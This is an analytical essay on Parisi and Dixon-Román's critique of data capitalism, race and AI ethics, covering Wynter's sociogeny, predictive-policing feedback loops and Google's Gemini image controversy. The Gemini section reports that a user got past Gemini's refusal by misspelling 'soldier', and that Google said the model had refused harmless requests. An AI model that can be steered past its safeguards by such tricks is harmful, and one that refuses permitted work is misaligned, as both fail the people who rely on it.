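# Luciana Parisi and Ezekiel Dixon-Román on data capitalism, race and AI ethics

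## Who are Parisi and Dixon-Román, and which ideas do they build on?

Luciana Parisi, a philosopher of technology, and Ezekiel Dixon-Román, a scholar of race and quantification, argue that companies profit from AI by drawing predictions from data, and that those predictions carry a colonial idea of the human into the future. They think the usual approaches to AI ethics, such as calls for transparency or better representation, leave that idea in place. They also think computing could take other forms, because no system of rules can settle everything in advance.

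Parisi is a professor at Duke University and wrote *Contagious Architecture* (2013), a book on computation, aesthetics and space. e-flux's *Dialogues on Recursive Colonialisms, Speculative Computation, and the Techno-social* (2021), a journal issue that she and Dixon-Román helped edit, also lists her as a former member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a British group of the 1990s that mixed philosophy with cybernetics and science fiction. Dixon-Román's background is in education. He wrote *Inheriting Possibility* (2017), on measurement and social reproduction in schooling, while at the University of Pennsylvania, where he spent fourteen and a half years. He moved to Teachers College, Columbia University, in January 2023, according to a conference profile, ASU+GSV Summit's *Ezekiel Dixon-Roman*. He treats race as a by-product of how institutions count and measure people, whereas most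 users of statistics would treat it as a trait people have before they are measured.

Parisi and Dixon-Román began publishing together in 2020. Their chapter *Data Capitalism, Sociogenic Prediction, and Recursive Indeterminacies* (2020) appeared in Mörtenböck and Mooshammer's *Data Publics* (2020). By data capitalism they mean an economy that profits from what data can be made to predict, not only from the data already collected, and by sociogenic prediction they mean prediction by machines that carries a society's racial code into decisions about the future. *Data capitalism and the counter futures of ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020), a six-page article published that September in *Communication and the Public*, appears from its abstract to fault AI ethics for overlooking the colonial ways of knowing inside the machine. In *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation* (2020), an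 essay for *Social Text*, they use recursive colonialism to mean a colonial order that renews itself by adapting to what disturbs it, and cosmo-computation to name their proposal for many forms of computing without one universal model.

They also belong to the Critical Computation Bureau, a collective of researchers in the United States, Britain and southern Italy whose other members are Tiziana Terranova, Oana Pârvan and Brian D'Aquino. The Bureau held an online symposium from 1 to 12 December 2020. In its announcement, *Recursive Colonialism, Artificial Intelligence, and Speculative Computation* (2020), the Bureau describes the symposium as an intervention in the politics of technology and race. Dialogues from the symposium filled issue 123 of the art journal *e-flux* in December 2021.

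Two articles followed in September 2025. *Recursive apocalypse*, which Dixon-Román and Parisi wrote with Pârvan and Terranova, treats fascism as part of recursive colonialism, according to its abstract. *Cosmocomputation and Negpoethics*, by Dixon-Román and Parisi, drops the hyphen from cosmo-computation and adds negpoethics, a contraction of "negative-political-ethics", for an ethics that starts from those whom the system negates. Most recently, each wrote a short chapter for *Learning Under Algorithmic Conditions* (2026), a collection that Dixon-Román edited with de Freitas, Curinga and colleagues. Parisi's chapter is about noise in computing, and Dixon-Román's is about the old philosophical split between an inner mind and an outer world.

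### Wynter's Man and the sociogenic principle

Much of this vocabulary comes from Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican literary scholar and philosopher. Wynter built on the work of Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique who published *Black Skin, White Masks* in 1952. Biologists explain an organism by phylogeny, the history of its species, and by ontogeny, its development in one lifetime. Fanon added sociogeny, the idea that human beings are also formed by a society and learn from it what they are.

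Wynter developed the idea in a 2001 essay, "Towards the Sociogenic Principle"; this account of it relies on Lentin's *A word on sociogeny and 'lived experience'* (2021). Fanon's education had taught him to think of himself as a normal human being, and to think of the normal human being as white. He therefore experienced himself, in Wynter's words, "as being both the norm and the Other". A white man with the same education would have noticed nothing odd, since his picture of himself matched his society's picture of the human. For Wynter, the same code shapes both men but only Fanon is in a position to see it, so his experience reveals more than what it is like to be Black in a colony. Her sociogenic principle is the general claim that a society's story of who is human shapes bodies and experience until it seems natural.

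In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, Wynter (2003) traces the history of the Western version of that story, which she calls Man. Man is the Western, white, bourgeois idea of the human. She objects that it "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself", which makes other ways of being human look like failures to be human.

On her account, the Church in medieval Europe described a person primarily as a religious subject, sinful by nature and in need of redemption. Heretics, infidels and idolaters fell outside this description. Renaissance humanists replaced it with a rational, political subject who owed obedience to the state and whose great danger was slavery to the passions. People who supposedly lacked reason now fell outside the description.

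The change came about through a legal difficulty. Spain's first claim to the Americas rested on the pope's grant of non-Christian lands, and on the doctrine that Christians could justly enslave the enemies of Christ. But nobody had preached Christ to the peoples of the Americas, so they could hardly have refused him. For a time Spanish expeditions took along a notary to read out a demand for submission and conversion, so that refusing it would count as refusing Christ. The crown's advisers eventually found a better argument in Aristotle, who had held that some people are slaves by nature. The humanist Ginés de Sepúlveda defended this view against the missionary Bartolomé de Las Casas in the mid-sixteenth century. Settlers went on taking land and labour much as before, but the justification had shifted from faith to nature.

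The second form of Man, which is bio-economic, took shape from the late eighteenth century. Wynter (2015), in *Human Being as Noun?*, calls this figure *homo oeconomicus* and traces it to Adam Smith and the Scottish Enlightenment. In this view, scarcity replaces sin and unreason as the great danger, and people escape it by earning, investing and accumulating. Evolution takes the place of God. Nobody can see directly whether they have been naturally selected, so success or failure in life serves as the proof, and the poor and the jobless appear to have been selected against. Black people are placed at the very bottom. Wynter credits Darwin with freeing the study of living things from older dogma, but she objects to using natural selection to explain who deserves what.

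Wynter argues that people come to feel such a story as fact partly because they credit the social order to gods, nature or evolution, and so lose sight of having made it themselves. Following the biologist James Danielli, she also proposes that a society's language of good and evil triggers the brain's chemical mechanism of reward and punishment, so that people feel in their bodies what kind of person it is good to be. They then seem to find confirmation of the story wherever they look. Medieval Christians, for example, felt the earth motionless under their feet and took this as a sign that God had condemned the home of fallen humanity to stay still.

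She takes a more familiar example, about schooling, from the Black American educator Carter G. Woodson, writing in 1933. Suppose a history course credits Europeans with nearly everything worth doing and Africans with nothing. White pupils learn that people like them achieve things, and Black pupils learn that people like them don't. Some of the Black pupils lose heart and their marks fall. Teachers who took the same course as children see those marks and conclude that the races differ in natural ability. The lesson can therefore seem true even if nobody in the school lies or wishes anyone harm.

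The example illustrates the mechanism but does not show that it explains real differences in results. Wynter points to a persistent gap between Black and white pupils in the United States, but differences in family income or school funding could also produce a gap. The chemistry is even more contested. Guilmette (2019), in *Unsettling the Coloniality of the Affects*, reports that critics have attacked Wynter's appeals to neurobiology, and answers that society's influence on the body is hard to study but no less worth studying. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but the specific claim about reward and punishment remains a hypothesis.

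Parisi and Dixon-Román adopt the mechanism, including its chemistry, and in the *Social Text* essay they extend it from human bodies to data and algorithms. This is a large step, because an algorithm has no pride or shame for a story to act on, and something else would have to carry the code.

### Racial capitalism

Their economic ideas come from Cedric Robinson, the political theorist who popularized the term "racial capitalism" in Black studies. The term means capitalism that draws value from racial divisions and maintains them. Robinson denied that capitalism had developed in a way that gradually erased these divisions, as one might expect if employers cared only about profit and were indifferent to their workers' race.

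*Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation* relies on an account of capitalism by Lisa Lowe, a scholar of colonialism. Capitalism expands, Lowe writes, "not through rendering all labor, resources, and markets across the world identical" but by seizing on colonial divisions. It marks out some regions for production and others for neglect, some populations for exploitation and others for disposal. Lowe's wording is broader than the definition in the Critical Computation Bureau's editorial for e-flux, which includes only extracting value from groups on the basis of race, whereas a neglected region may yield nothing to anyone. If the theory covers neglect as well as extraction, a group that a company ignores can count as evidence for it just as well as a group that the company exploits, and it becomes harder to say what would count against the theory.

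Robinson and Wynter also fit together less smoothly than Parisi and Dixon-Román imply. Wynter treats the idea of the human as more fundamental than capitalism. In the 2003 essay, Wynter calls the capitalist mode of production indispensable to the present idea of Man, "but only a proximate function" of it. Parisi and Dixon-Román often put capital first, as when they identify the intellectual basis of enslavement with capital's strategies of accumulation. The order affects what would have to change. On Wynter's view, a fairer economy would still need a new answer to the question of who is human. If capital comes first, a new answer would achieve little while the old one remained profitable.

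### Recursion in two senses

Parisi and Dixon-Román connect these theories to computers through the idea of recursion. In *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation* they use the word in two senses, for feedback from a system's outputs to its inputs and for a step in a procedure that calls the same procedure again.

A feedback loop forms, for example, when a school uses test scores to decide who enters an advanced class, and the class then raises its pupils' scores. This year's results shape next year's placements, which shape later results. Such a loop has no natural end, and it can absorb disturbances from outside. If parents protest, the school may add a second test or move the pass mark, and the sorting continues in an altered form. Parisi and Dixon-Román stress this capacity. Following the philosopher of technology Yuk Hui, they picture recursion as a spiral, because each turn meets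 something new and does not return to quite the same place.

*Learning Under Algorithmic Conditions* gives Euclid's method of finding the largest number that divides two others as an ancient example of recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. For 48 and 18, the method first divides 48 by 18, which leaves a remainder of 12. It then divides 18 by 12, which leaves 6, and 12 by 6, which leaves nothing. Each step applies the same procedure to a smaller version of the problem. The procedure stops when the remainder is zero, and the last number it divided by, 6, is the answer. The method uses nothing but the two starting numbers, so 48 and 18 always give 6, whatever people think of the result.

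The colonial order that adapts to resistance is a feedback loop in this sense, and has little in common with Euclid's method, which doesn't adapt. But when Parisi and Dixon-Román write about the limits of computing, they draw on a theorem about procedures. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. They connect this with indeterminacy, meaning what a system cannot settle in advance by its own rules. A school or an empire, though, may be unpredictable for ordinary reasons unrelated to Turing's proof, and the proof alone doesn't show whether either of them can last.

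The essay sometimes relies on a phrase to move from one sense to the other. In programming, "divide and conquer" means breaking a problem into smaller ones of the same kind, solving those and combining the answers. Parisi and Dixon-Román treat this as the general form of recursion in computing, and say that the colonial language is no accident. But Euclid's method is recursive and breaks nothing into parts; it only replaces one pair of numbers with a smaller pair. Dividing a problem also need not involve ruling people, as when a programmer sorts a list of names by repeatedly halving it. The phrase may well reflect the culture in which computer scientists adopted it, but it is poor evidence that recursive procedures do colonial work. Feedback loops are a better place to look for that evidence, particularly in AI systems that learn from records their own earlier decisions helped to produce.

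## How do they think prediction turns data into profit and reproduces race?

### Profit from what data can become

One person's online purchase record is worth almost nothing, but a company with millions of them can sell forecasts of who will buy next or who will miss a loan payment. Its customers pay before anyone knows whether the forecasts are right. In the abstract of their 2020 article, Dixon-Román and Parisi argue that data capitalism depends on "what data can become". They say that calculating probabilities already extracts surplus value, Marx's term for the value workers produce beyond what they receive in wages. They also mention three paradigms of prediction but don't name them in the abstract.

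Data's value may take years to appear. Mörtenböck and Mooshammer (2020), in their *Introduction* to *Data Publics*, quote Parisi and Dixon-Román's chapter on a form of production that "preserves within itself the future value of data". For example, hardly anyone who ran an internet forum in 2010 expected the posts to be worth much, but AI companies later used such text to train chatbots.

The 2020 abstract uses "science fiction capital", a term from the British cultural theorist Mark Fisher, for the idea that the future can earn money in the present. *Science Fiction Capital* (2010), a blog post on Fisher's 2001 essay of the same name, summarises part of his argument as the claim that films about the future are often political statements about the present. The word "capital" ties such fictions to investment. A story about the future attracts money, the money pays for some of what the story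 described, and the story becomes easier to believe.

Parisi connects this to race in *Golemology, Machines of Flight, and SF Capital* (2021), a dialogue with the sound artist Steve Goodman. Parisi argues that science fiction capital depends on "the future profit of colonial data whose value is undecided" until someone selects, combines or owns the data. Parisi's example is Jordan Peele's film *Get Out* (2017), in which a white family plans to transplant white people's minds into young Black bodies. The family values the bodies for their future use and doesn't care about the people in them. Parisi sees a similar relation between technology companies and the hidden workers who train and correct AI systems.

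Those workers matter to the economics because surplus value, in Marx's sense, requires labour. People who label images for low pay are clearly working for someone, which is less clear of people who only leave a trail of clicks. But a company can profit from low pay in any industry, whether or not it sells predictions. Insurers were also making money from the future long before computers existed. Prediction may be more distinctive in helping to bring about what it forecasts. If a lender rates a neighbourhood as risky and charges higher interest there, more borrowers fall behind, and the rating then looks sound.

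### Two kinds of modelling

The *Data Publics* chapter distinguishes data modelling from computational modelling. This account follows Scannell (2026), in *Machining Coloniality and Learning Otherwise*. In data modelling, people use statistics to make sense of data they already have. An analyst might use last year's burglary records to check whether badly lit streets had more burglaries than well-lit ones. In computational modelling, people judge an algorithm by how accurately it predicts, even if nobody can interpret how it does so. They might feed the same records into a program and ask only which ten streets are most likely to have a burglary tomorrow. *Statistical Intelligence and Data Capitalism*, TU Wien's summary of a talk by Parisi, describes a related shift from fixed algorithmic patterns to algorithms that learn and evolve.

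Predictive policing is the chapter's main case, but it fits the distinction imperfectly. PredPol, the best-known program of the 2010s, treated crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the crime rate in an area at time t:

μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's steady background rate, and the sum adds a term for each past incident, with tᵢ the time it happened. θ sets how strong the aftershocks are, and ω sets how fast they fade. Anyone who knows some statistics can interpret this model, so if PredPol sends police to the wrong places, the reason need not be that nobody understands it.

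Other crime-prediction programs draw on how predators hunt or how species of grass compete, and Scannell argues that such models use natural processes to support a racial order. This fits Wynter's idea that people mistake a social story for nature, since an officer who reads a map of "aftershocks" may forget that other officers supplied the incident data. But the argument would need evidence from police stations, because officers may pay no attention to where the mathematics came from.

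### How race enters the prediction

To judge an algorithm by its accuracy, people need a target for it to predict, which in predictive policing is "crime" as the police define it. Parisi and Dixon-Román point out, in Scannell's account, that a system could search for other problems, such as "threats to democracy". One could add unpaid wages, which also do harm but aren't shown on a map of likely burglaries.

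The police also produce the records used to test the program's accuracy. A forecast counts as accurate if police record crime where the program predicted it. If officers have watched Black districts more closely for decades, the old records contain more offences from those districts, and the program forecasts more crime there. Officers who follow the forecasts then produce the new records used to test them. This loop is the core of sociogenic prediction. It also suggests that the categories and records people give an algorithm could carry Wynter's code into it.

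Scannell adds that success is hard to check, because crimes the software prevents can't be counted, and if it fails, its effects are hard to separate from everything else happening in the city. Vaccine researchers face the same difficulty and deal with it by comparing randomly assigned groups. Brantingham and colleagues did something similar with police patrols in Los Angeles. On some days human analysts chose 20 places to patrol, and on other days an algorithm chose them. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) report in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two kinds of day.

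That result counts against Scannell's claim that the one constant in such software seems to be that it "exacerbates racial disparities in enforcement". But it doesn't show that the software is unbiased. The analysts may have sent officers to much the same districts as the software did, in which case the trial compared one biased method with another. The trial also didn't measure what happens when arrests feed back into the forecasts over a long period.

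### What happens when patrols make the records

To see how the feedback works, suppose two districts have 100 offences each. The police send 60 patrols to the first and 40 to the second, and each patrol records one offence, so the records show 60 offences in the first district and 40 in the second. If the police divide the next patrols in proportion to these records, they send 60 and 40 again and get the same result. The gap doesn't grow, but the police never learn that both districts have the same number of offences.

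If the police favour the busier-looking district more strongly, dividing patrols in proportion to the squares of the records (3,600 and 1,600), the split becomes about 69 to 31. It becomes 84 to 16 in the next round and 96 to 4 in the one after that.

In the first version the forecast is also perfectly accurate, since the police expected 60 and 40 and found 60 and 40. A company could truthfully advertise that accuracy. Mistaken forecasts usually cost somebody money, but this bias never shows up as an error, so a firm can profit from a racially skewed prediction without anyone there wanting it to be skewed. However, the money here comes from selling software to a public body, so policing is a better example of how prediction repeats a racial pattern than of how it produces surplus value.

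Ensign and colleagues model the loop mathematically as an urn of red and black balls, which stand for the records of two neighbourhoods. Each day someone draws a ball, and its colour determines which neighbourhood the only officer visits. The ball goes back in the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too. When the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls is random, with a distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. With 60 red and 40 black, the share averages 60 per cent over many runs, as in the example above, though a single run may settle several points higher or lower.

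When crime rates differ, the loop turns even a tiny difference into a total one. If the officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the second neighbourhood eventually gets all the patrols. This happens whatever the records showed at the start, so in this case the loop doesn't preserve old prejudice. It can take a very long time, however. By the urn's arithmetic, moving from an even split to a nine-to-one split would take billions of times as many records as the police began with.

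The process runs much faster when old records expire, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with drug data from Oakland, California. One area started with 609 recorded incidents and another, which they picked at random, with 7. Daily drug use in the first area, as estimated from public health surveys, was only about 1.6 times that in the second, so the first should have received 61 per cent of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, it came to receive all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

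They propose discarding a share of the crimes that police discover in each district, equal to the share of police time spent there. In the example with 60 and 40 patrols, this removes 36 of the first district's 60 records and 16 of the second's 40. That leaves 24 in each, so the next patrols split evenly. In simulations of PredPol, the same correction brought the forecasts close to the right ratio, though they remained noisy.

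The correction assumes that officers discover offences at the true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and warn that the correction may fail without it. If officers search teenagers in one district and drive past them in the other, the records will differ even after the correction. The correction also leaves the police's definition of crime unchanged, and that is the part of the process Parisi and Dixon-Román most want to question.

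Semsar and colleagues tested the loop on Baltimore's crime records, simulating 300 days from January 2019. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older practice of sending police where recent crimes cluster on a map. They tried eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol was fairer between Black and White neighbourhoods in five of the eight settings when they compared shares of police, and in six when they compared police with crime. But its bias grew faster on most measures.

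The direction of the bias depended on which crime records PredPol used. When Semsar and colleagues gave it only aggravated assaults, police shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When they gave it all crimes, police shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, although Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. So the choice of target can matter even more than Parisi and Dixon-Román need for their argument, because it can reverse the racial effect. But a feedback loop has no inherent racial direction, and simple crime maps can produce one without computational modelling.

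The Baltimore figures also have limits. Semsar and colleagues treat the city's database as a complete list of crimes, so their simulation omits offences that police overlooked for years. It also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. Equal numbers of officers may not mean equal treatment either. Semsar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michelle Alexander, who argues that police tend to bring a sense of safety to White neighbourhoods and fear to Black ones.

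None of this work tests the claim about Man. The urn would behave the same way if the two neighbourhoods had identical residents and the police had happened to visit one first. Testing the claim would require evidence from the people who decide what to predict. Police chiefs may choose burglary over unpaid wages because they share a picture of who is fully human, or because burglary victims call the police and unpaid workers usually don't. Both explanations could be true, and patrol counts can't distinguish between them.

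### Recursive colonialism

Parisi and Dixon-Román believe something like this loop works on a far larger scale. In recursive colonialism, the colonial order absorbs a crisis that threatens it and emerges renewed. Their main example in *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation* is the COVID-19 pandemic. The virus interrupted business worldwide, and the response was confinement and a near-total dependence on digital systems, which they call "automated incarceration". On their account, this response protected the accumulation of capital, spread policing through everyday technology and came with renewed violence against Black people. They add that staying at home was not equivalent to the long history of racial imprisonment. They also see the Black Lives Matter uprising of 2020 as a refusal that the order had failed to absorb.

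Part of this has a simpler explanation. Governments told people to stay at home because a dangerous virus was spreading, and the closures cost many businesses a lot of money. To show that a colonial order renewed itself, one would want to follow a particular system through the crisis, such as a tool that police might acquire to enforce quarantine and later keep for use in Black districts. The essay's argument is much more general than that.

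In the abstract of "Recursive apocalypse" (2025), Dixon-Román and colleagues describe planetary computation as a new pattern of the colonial seizures in the Americas, Africa, Asia and Europe. They argue that the mass deployment of AI is now intensifying racial capitalism, and they see fascism as part of the same continuous logic. In the abstract of "Cosmocomputation and Negpoethics" (2025), Dixon-Román and Parisi argue that the order must tame whatever it can't foresee, that it tries to do so through war on dispossessed populations, and that it never fully succeeds.

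Terranova, one of their collaborators in the Critical Computation Bureau, applies the idea to the borders of the Mediterranean in *Technology, Postcoloniality, and the Mediterranean* (2021), written with Chambers. In the usual story, science began on the northern shore, and the lands to the south and east have only the technology they import. Terranova argues that this story helps to justify a global division of labour, in which the Mediterranean serves as a laboratory for border surveillance and military policing. Migrants bring knowledge north, but they have to adapt it to the north's purposes.

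Chambers, a cultural theorist in Naples, agrees about the history and calls the Mediterranean a "colonial lake" because London, Paris and Rome ruled it directly for much of the twentieth century. But Chambers finds the term "recursive" "perhaps too inclusive" and points out that self-regulating loops sometimes break down or die out. In reply, Terranova defends mathematics and programming as creative practices but doesn't answer this objection.

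Chambers has identified a real weakness, because a pattern can repeat without being a feedback loop. In the policing case, researchers can trace how patrols produce records and how those records lead to more patrols. Terranova finds a similar hierarchy in stories about ancient science, in colonial rule and at today's borders, but doesn't trace how each led to the next. Researchers could try to trace a loop by checking each link. For example, states might close the legal routes into Europe, so that more people cross by boat. Coastguards would then count more illegal crossings, and governments would cite the count when they pay for more surveillance.

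Very little could count against the theory in its general form. Parisi and Dixon-Román can say that the colonial order absorbed any crisis it survives, and if the order cracks, they have already written that recursive colonialism is "breakable". Even the end of direct European rule in the Mediterranean can be interpreted as renewal in another form. Such a flexible concept may help historians notice continuities they would otherwise miss, but it redescribes them without explaining them. An explanation would have to specify which crises the order can absorb, and how.

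A narrower version of the theory would be more useful because evidence could show it to be wrong. Suppose that protests lead several cities to give up predictive policing. If recursive colonialism is at work, the old racial pattern of police stops should return within a few years, perhaps through new software or officers' own habits. It would count strongly against the theory if the pattern faded in most of those cities and did not come back. If it did return, researchers would still have to show that the police had adapted to the change, since lasting differences in poverty might restore the same pattern without any loop.

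## What do they think AI ethics misses?

In the abstract of their 2020 article, Dixon-Román and Parisi list four approaches scholars have taken to AI ethics: transparency, the politics of representation, moral norms and refusal. They agree with these scholars that treating one model of technology as universal is a problem. But they think all four approaches miss "the postcolonial epistemology of the machine", meaning the theory of knowledge that colonial history has left in the machine. Such a theory determines who creates the categories, whom they describe, and what counts as a correct answer. They don't explain in the abstract why each approach falls short, but their other essays suggest some reasons.

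### The four approaches

Even if companies showed how their systems work, as supporters of transparency want, someone could understand every term in a formula such as PredPol's and still accept police records as the measure of crime.

People who work on the politics of representation ask who appears in the data and whether a system works equally well for everyone. A well-known example is Gender Shades, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. One program misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Witnesses have since cited the study in Congress, according to *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024).

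In *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation*, Parisi and Dixon-Román object to diversity that admits other forms of knowledge only under one universal system. *Haunting, Blackness, and Algorithmic Thought* (Dixon-Román and Amaro, 2021) discusses a *New York Times* feature that let readers adjust computer-generated faces by age, mood, gender and race. Every group can appear, but only as a setting within a single model. Better representation can also do harm. If a face-recognition program becomes more accurate for Black faces, police who already watch Black districts closely can identify more of the people they stop.

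Moral norms usually take the form of published principles. Google's 2018 principles began with a promise to be socially beneficial, which leaves open who decides what benefits society. Parisi and Dixon-Román would probably add that norms written for all humanity can have Wynter's Man as their unstated model of a human being. Lewis (2021) similarly argues in *From Impoverished Intelligence to Abundant Intelligences* that AI's persistent biases are symptoms of an epistemology problem.

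The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Prototyping AI ethics futures* says refusal can mean opting out of data-driven technology in everyday life or pressing for change from inside a technology company. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Parisi and Dixon-Román's objection to refusal is harder to reconstruct, because they call for refusal themselves. In the *Social Text* essay they say that refusing technological universalism "also requires that computation as we know it must change". Presumably they object to refusal that goes no further than not taking part.

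### Is the machine to blame?

In the 2020 abstract, Parisi and Dixon-Román blame biased results on a continuous "re-territorialization" rather than on the machine itself, even if the machine carries a colonial theory of knowledge. The term comes from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari and means recapturing something that had broken loose. Parisi and Dixon-Román argue that computing keeps opening up new ways of knowing, and colonial capital keeps pulling them back into its service. They therefore reject technological determinism, the view that a technology fixes its own social effects. The *Social Text* essay gives part of the reason: the technical machine is "not simply a mirror" of established knowledge, because errors and accidents are part of how it learns.

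In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The bias came from the choice of a financial target, much as Parisi and Dixon-Román would expect, and the mathematics did not require that choice.

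Still, Parisi and Dixon-Román go too far when they write that the problem "has nothing to do with the technical machine". In the Oakland simulations of predictive policing, a new rule for updating the forecasts corrected most of the error, so a technical change had a racial effect. They could reply that people choose the rule too, but then "the technical machine" means only what computing could do in principle, and nobody could ever find a bias in that. Their claim works better as one about responsibility, that a company can't excuse a biased product by saying this is simply what algorithms do.

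### The Gemini images

According to the 2020 abstract, AI ethics overlooks the colonial order. One can accept this and still think that corrections do some good, since a hospital could fix its program and save lives without changing that order. In *Noisy Compression and Colonial Violence*, Parisi (2026) makes the more troubling claim that correcting bias can itself repeat the colonial order. Her example is Google's chatbot Gemini.

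Google added an image generator to Gemini in early February 2024. It refused a user's request for an image of a German soldier in 1943, but when the user misspelled the word as "Solidier", it produced several images of people of colour in German uniforms, according to Bangkok Post's *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*. Other images that spread online showed Black founding fathers of the United States and a woman as pope. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) reports that the tool also often failed to fulfil requests for images of white people. Conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias.

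Google first responded that showing a wide range of people is "generally a good thing" but had missed the mark here, in a statement reproduced on downes.ca. It then stopped Gemini from generating images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want to see only one ethnicity. He wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" and that, separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. He said that a user who asks for a Black teacher or a white veterinarian should get one.

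Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes and more testing. That August, Google began to restore images of people with a new model, Imagen 3, at first for paying users in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming (testers deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), but doesn't say what it changed about race.

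Parisi draws a different lesson from the system, which Google designed to correct its data and fight discrimination. She argues that in the process it learned to generate excluded people as marked bodies, and also learned "that whiteness must remain unmarked". Linguists call a form unmarked when it needs no label, as when people call a woman a "nurse" but a man a "male nurse". Parisi follows the philosopher Denise Ferreira da Silva, who argues that the ruling subject of modern thought passes as universal and stays invisible, while everyone else appears as different. Because a correction that adds difference leaves this arrangement in place, Parisi concludes that it is an illusion to think one can adjust "the code of racial capitalism" by retooling it for equality.

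Her phrase fits the fault in earlier image generators better than it fits Gemini's. Many image collections contain mostly white people, so a user who asked an earlier generator for a doctor would tend to get a white man without mentioning race. Whiteness was unmarked in the plain sense that users didn't have to specify it. Gemini did almost the opposite, since users who wanted a white person had to say so, and often didn't get one even then. Gemini's refusals are better evidence for Parisi. If users could get a Black teacher by asking for one, but couldn't get a white teacher the same way, the system was treating race as something only people who aren't white have.

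But Google's explanation could account for the refusals too. An over-cautious model might refuse any request that mentions race, and users would complain most about the refusals that annoyed them. Someone could have tested the two explanations by sending Gemini the same requests with only the race changed, and by asking for samurai or Zulu warriors as well as German soldiers. If Google was right, the samurai should also have come out racially mixed, but if Parisi was right, they should have stayed Japanese while the Germans changed. The viral images aren't enough to show which explanation is right, because people posted the most startling ones, and the Associated Press couldn't verify the prompts behind them, according to WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*.

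The case therefore doesn't support Parisi's reading over Google's, but the two are partly compatible. Raghavan explains how the tuning failed, and Parisi asks why Google thought of racial justice as a matter of varied faces in the first place. There is better support for a more modest version of her claim, that a careless correction can do racial harm, though not that every correction must. The Week's *Artificial history* argues that Google succeeded only in erasing real historical crimes, and a racially mixed Wehrmacht does hide what the Nazi army was fighting for. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* adds that such errors seem to confirm the fears of people who already believe that others are replacing white people.

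### Noise

Google treated the soldiers as errors to remove. For Parisi they are meaningful noise, and her argument relies on Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication of 1948. Shannon measured the information in a source by its entropy, which is the average uncertainty about its next message:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible message. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to predict. Noise is also unpredictable, so a noisy signal can have high entropy even if the receiver can't learn anything from it about what the sender meant. Parisi draws on the philosopher Cecile Malaspina's idea that someone therefore has to decide where information ends and noise begins, and that this decision is philosophical as well as technical.

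Whether Gemini's images were mistakes depends on whose message one has in mind, because they didn't match the user's request but did follow Google's instruction to show a range of people. Parisi goes further and says that whatever the world of Man negates as noise comes back as "negative information". On her reading, the Black soldiers bring back into view a racial violence that the correction was supposed to have dealt with.

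She compares this with a scene in Frederick Douglass's account of slavery where a slaveholder whips Douglass's Aunt Hester and she screams. Though the scream contains no words, the theorist Fred Moten hears in it a disturbance that the master's order can't absorb. The comparison's main weakness is that Hester was in pain and had something to protest against, whereas Gemini's images expressed nobody's suffering. The images may still prompt people to think about racism, but then the meaning comes from the viewers. It can't come from Shannon's theory, since he deliberately left meaning out.

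### Two other criticisms that Parisi rejects

Parisi also disagrees with other critics of technology. In *Black Feminist Tools, Critique, and Techno-poethics* (Parisi and Ferreira da Silva 2021), she objects to the view that a "master algorithm" now controls everything, sorting people by race and gender while human thought decays. Critics who hold this view mourn the loss of free human reason to machines. Parisi replies that this idea of reason has always been tied to racism. She cites Louis Chude-Sokei, a scholar of Black culture and technology, on nineteenth-century writers who compared enslaved Black people with automata because both could supposedly carry out tasks and imitate choices but not originate ideas. Describing AI as a mindless servant, or as a servant that has become the master, repeats that comparison.

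Other critics want to repurpose the tools. Among them Parisi includes accelerationists, who hope to push automation beyond capitalism, xenofeminists, who want to use technology against the existing order of gender, and her own collaborator Terranova. They hope automation could free people from work and leave more time for care. Parisi grants that they take technology seriously, but says that giving machines new ends isn't enough while they remain instruments serving Man's progress. She quotes the poet Audre Lorde, who warned that when people use the tools of a racist patriarchy to examine it, "only the most narrow parameters of change are possible".

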